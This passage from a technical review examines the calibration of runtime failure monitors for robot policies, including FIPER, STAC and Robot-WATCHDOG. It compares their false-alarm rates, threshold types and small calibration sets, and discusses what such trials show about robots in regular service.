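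In the three simulated tasks, which had 50 calibration runs each, the second alarm hardly helped, since an alarm that is nearly always on can rule out few false alarms. Flagging uncertain actions alone gave false-alarm rates of 46%, 39% and 57%, and requiring both alarms lowered these only to 43%, 38% and 56%.

The columns are not fully comparable, because the figures for unfamiliar observations alone come from a different type of threshold. All the figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the window length and threshold type for each method were chosen by their results on the test tasks.

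These choices can change a result considerably. In the FIPER paper's tests, STAC flagged 25% of the successful chair runs and caught every failure. In the original trial, which used a different statistical distance and no sliding window, it flagged 10% of the successful runs and caught 80% of the failures on the same recordings.

### Thresholds that change during a run

A robot's scores often rise and fall with the stages of a task, so FIPER's tests compare a constant threshold with two that vary over time. The constant threshold comes from ordinary trajectory calibration. One of the varying thresholds is a band for whole runs, like the one in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*. The constant threshold and the band both control the chance of a false alarm over a full run, if the assumptions hold.

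The third sets a separate limit for each planning step at the full target false-alarm rate, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the length of the run. The rope runs averaged 55 steps. With a 5% target and independent steps, 94% of valid runs of that length would have at least one false alarm. The real figure is lower because the sliding windows overlap, which makes neighbouring steps highly dependent, but there is no longer a bound on it.

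Averaged over the two hardware tasks and the three simulated ones, the results were:

| Threshold | Both alarms required | Either alarm sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 13% false alarms, 59% of failures caught | 57% false alarms, 93% caught |
| Band for whole runs | 16% false alarms, 72% caught | 82% false alarms, 98% caught |
| Separate limit for each step | 35% false alarms, 91% caught | 95% false alarms, 100% caught |

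Separate limits more than doubled FIPER's false alarms but gave earlier warnings. With them, the average alarm came after 30% of the maximum run length, compared with 45% for the constant threshold and 47% for the band. The paper's headline results use the separate limits, the only threshold with no guarantee against false alarms.

Both kinds of time-varying threshold also assume that successful runs follow a similar schedule. If a robot misses an object and grasps it on the second attempt, the monitor compares its scores with those of robots that have already moved on to the next step. Its scores can then look abnormal even if the run succeeds. Late moments are also a problem when successful runs differ in length, because only the longest calibration runs provide scores for them.

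### What ten calibration runs can support

FIPER's observation score uses a trained network, and the method's guarantee requires the runs that train this network to be separate from the runs that set the threshold. The tests used the same successful runs for both. Reusing training data this way is likely to make the calibration scores too low and produce extra false alarms.

The paper reports that using the same runs for training and calibration worked well in practice, but later suggests that separate data and a larger calibration set might bring the false-alarm rates closer to their targets. Splitting the ten runs in half would leave only five for calibration. STAC doesn't need this split because it has no network of its own to train.

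Randomness in training can also affect the false-alarm rate. In the chair task, the rate for unfamiliar observations alone had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across five random seeds, even though the ten calibration runs and the test recordings stayed the same.

An uncorrected quantile, which uses n instead of n + 1 in the threshold formula, also causes extra false alarms. With ten calibration runs and a 10% target, the correct formula selects the highest score and gives an average false-alarm rate of 9.1%. The uncorrected one selects the second highest and gives 18.2%. With 100 runs, the two rates are 9.9% and 10.9%, so the correction matters most on physical robots, where runs are scarce.

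Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, use an uncorrected quantile, so they describe their target as approximate. Their monitor tracks the objects in a scene and the robot's gripper, then compares their paths and relative positions with those in expert demonstrations. It can therefore detect a misplaced cup without reacting to a change in lighting. They tested it on recordings of six tasks, such as setting a table and sorting waste on a conveyor belt.

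Rolland and colleagues report that the false-alarm rate did not match the target. With α at 5%, the monitor flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal steps, and with α at 99%, between 10% and 15%. However, the target applies to whole runs, while the measured rate applies to single steps, so these figures don't show whether the monitor met its target. If the monitor flags 3% of steps, those steps could all fall in 3% of the runs or be spread over every run.

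The paper's main results after calibration average over values of α from 80% to 95%. By the paper's definition, these settings would allow 80% to 95% of valid runs to contain at least one false alarm. The false alarm rate per step can still be modest, but a latching gate with such a threshold could stop most valid runs. The monitor that compares paths directly worked best with α between 5% and 15%. A second version, which uses a network to predict how the objects will move, became competitive only with α above 85%.

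### Tasks missing from calibration

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tests a monitor on tasks for which it has no calibration runs. The robot's policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Unlike the other monitors here, this one learns its score from failed runs as well as successful ones, though its threshold still comes only from successful runs.

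The hardware tests used a robot arm for two groups of four tasks. In one group, the arm put coloured cubes in a container or stacked them, and in the other it placed a toy duck or a carrot in a bowl. The monitor trained on three tasks in each group, and the fourth was unseen. The published results are averages over targets of 15%, 20% and 25%.

For the familiar tasks, each group had 12 calibration runs. Calibration uses only successful runs, and the policy succeeded in a little over 60% of runs, so about seven were usable. The method uses 30% of these to estimate the average score and the rest, about five runs, to set the width of the band. For the unseen task, the threshold came from about 22 successful test runs on the three familiar tasks.

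For the hardware tests, the paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm, but no separate false-alarm rate. The false-alarm and miss rates add up to twice the gap between balanced accuracy and 100%, so the false-alarm rate can't be higher than that. On the cube tasks, balanced accuracy was 96.6% for familiar tasks and 91.4% for unseen ones, so the false-alarm rates were at most about 7% and 17%. On the kitchen tasks, both false-alarm rates were at most about 6%.

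All four rates were below the average target of 20%, even on unseen tasks. The bound doesn't guarantee this for unseen tasks, because their runs are not exchangeable with runs of the old tasks, and the paper describes exchangeability as only approximately true in that case. In simulation, successful runs had similarly low scores on familiar and unseen tasks, which may explain why the thresholds transferred well. The samples were also small, so luck may have contributed to the low rates.

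The same trial also tested SAFE-MLP, an earlier classifier, which did not transfer as well. Its balanced accuracy was 99.2% on the familiar cube tasks but 79.7% on unseen ones, so the sum of its false-alarm and miss rates rose from under 2% to about 41%. The published figures don't show how much of this increase came from false alarms.

The hardware alarms again had no effect on the robot. In a separate simulation, the policy proposed several sequences of actions at each decision, and the robot carried out the one with the lowest failure score from the monitor. This raised the success rate from 83.4% to 87.4%. Because this method has no threshold, an error in the score may lead to a slightly worse action but can't stop a run.

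### From test runs to regular service

None of these trials followed a robot in regular service. They provide no false-flag rate for a deployed gate, no record of interventions or stopped missions, and no measurement of how operators respond to repeated false alarms.

Their test sets also contain far more failures than an operator of a reliable robot would see. In the chair trial, half of the runs failed, and only one of STAC's nine alarms was false. If a robot in service failed in one run out of 100 and STAC kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, STAC would raise 99 false alarms and eight correct ones in 1,000 runs, so about 93% of its alarms would be false. If a worker needed two minutes to check each false alarm, checking all 99 would take more than three hours.

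The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on the job. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* gives the example of a warehouse, where a misplaced object is often harmless but a person has to check every false alarm. In surgical assistance, an earlier warning may justify more false alarms. The paper also cautions that FIPER's balanced accuracy of 78% may be too low for an assembly line.

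A log of stopped missions would not be enough to measure the false-alarm rate in service, because nobody can observe whether a robot stopped by an alarm would have completed its task. Where a failure does no serious harm, an operator could let a random sample of flagged runs continue and count how many succeed. If a failure could injure someone, experts would have to judge from the recordings whether each stop was necessary, and they could be wrong.
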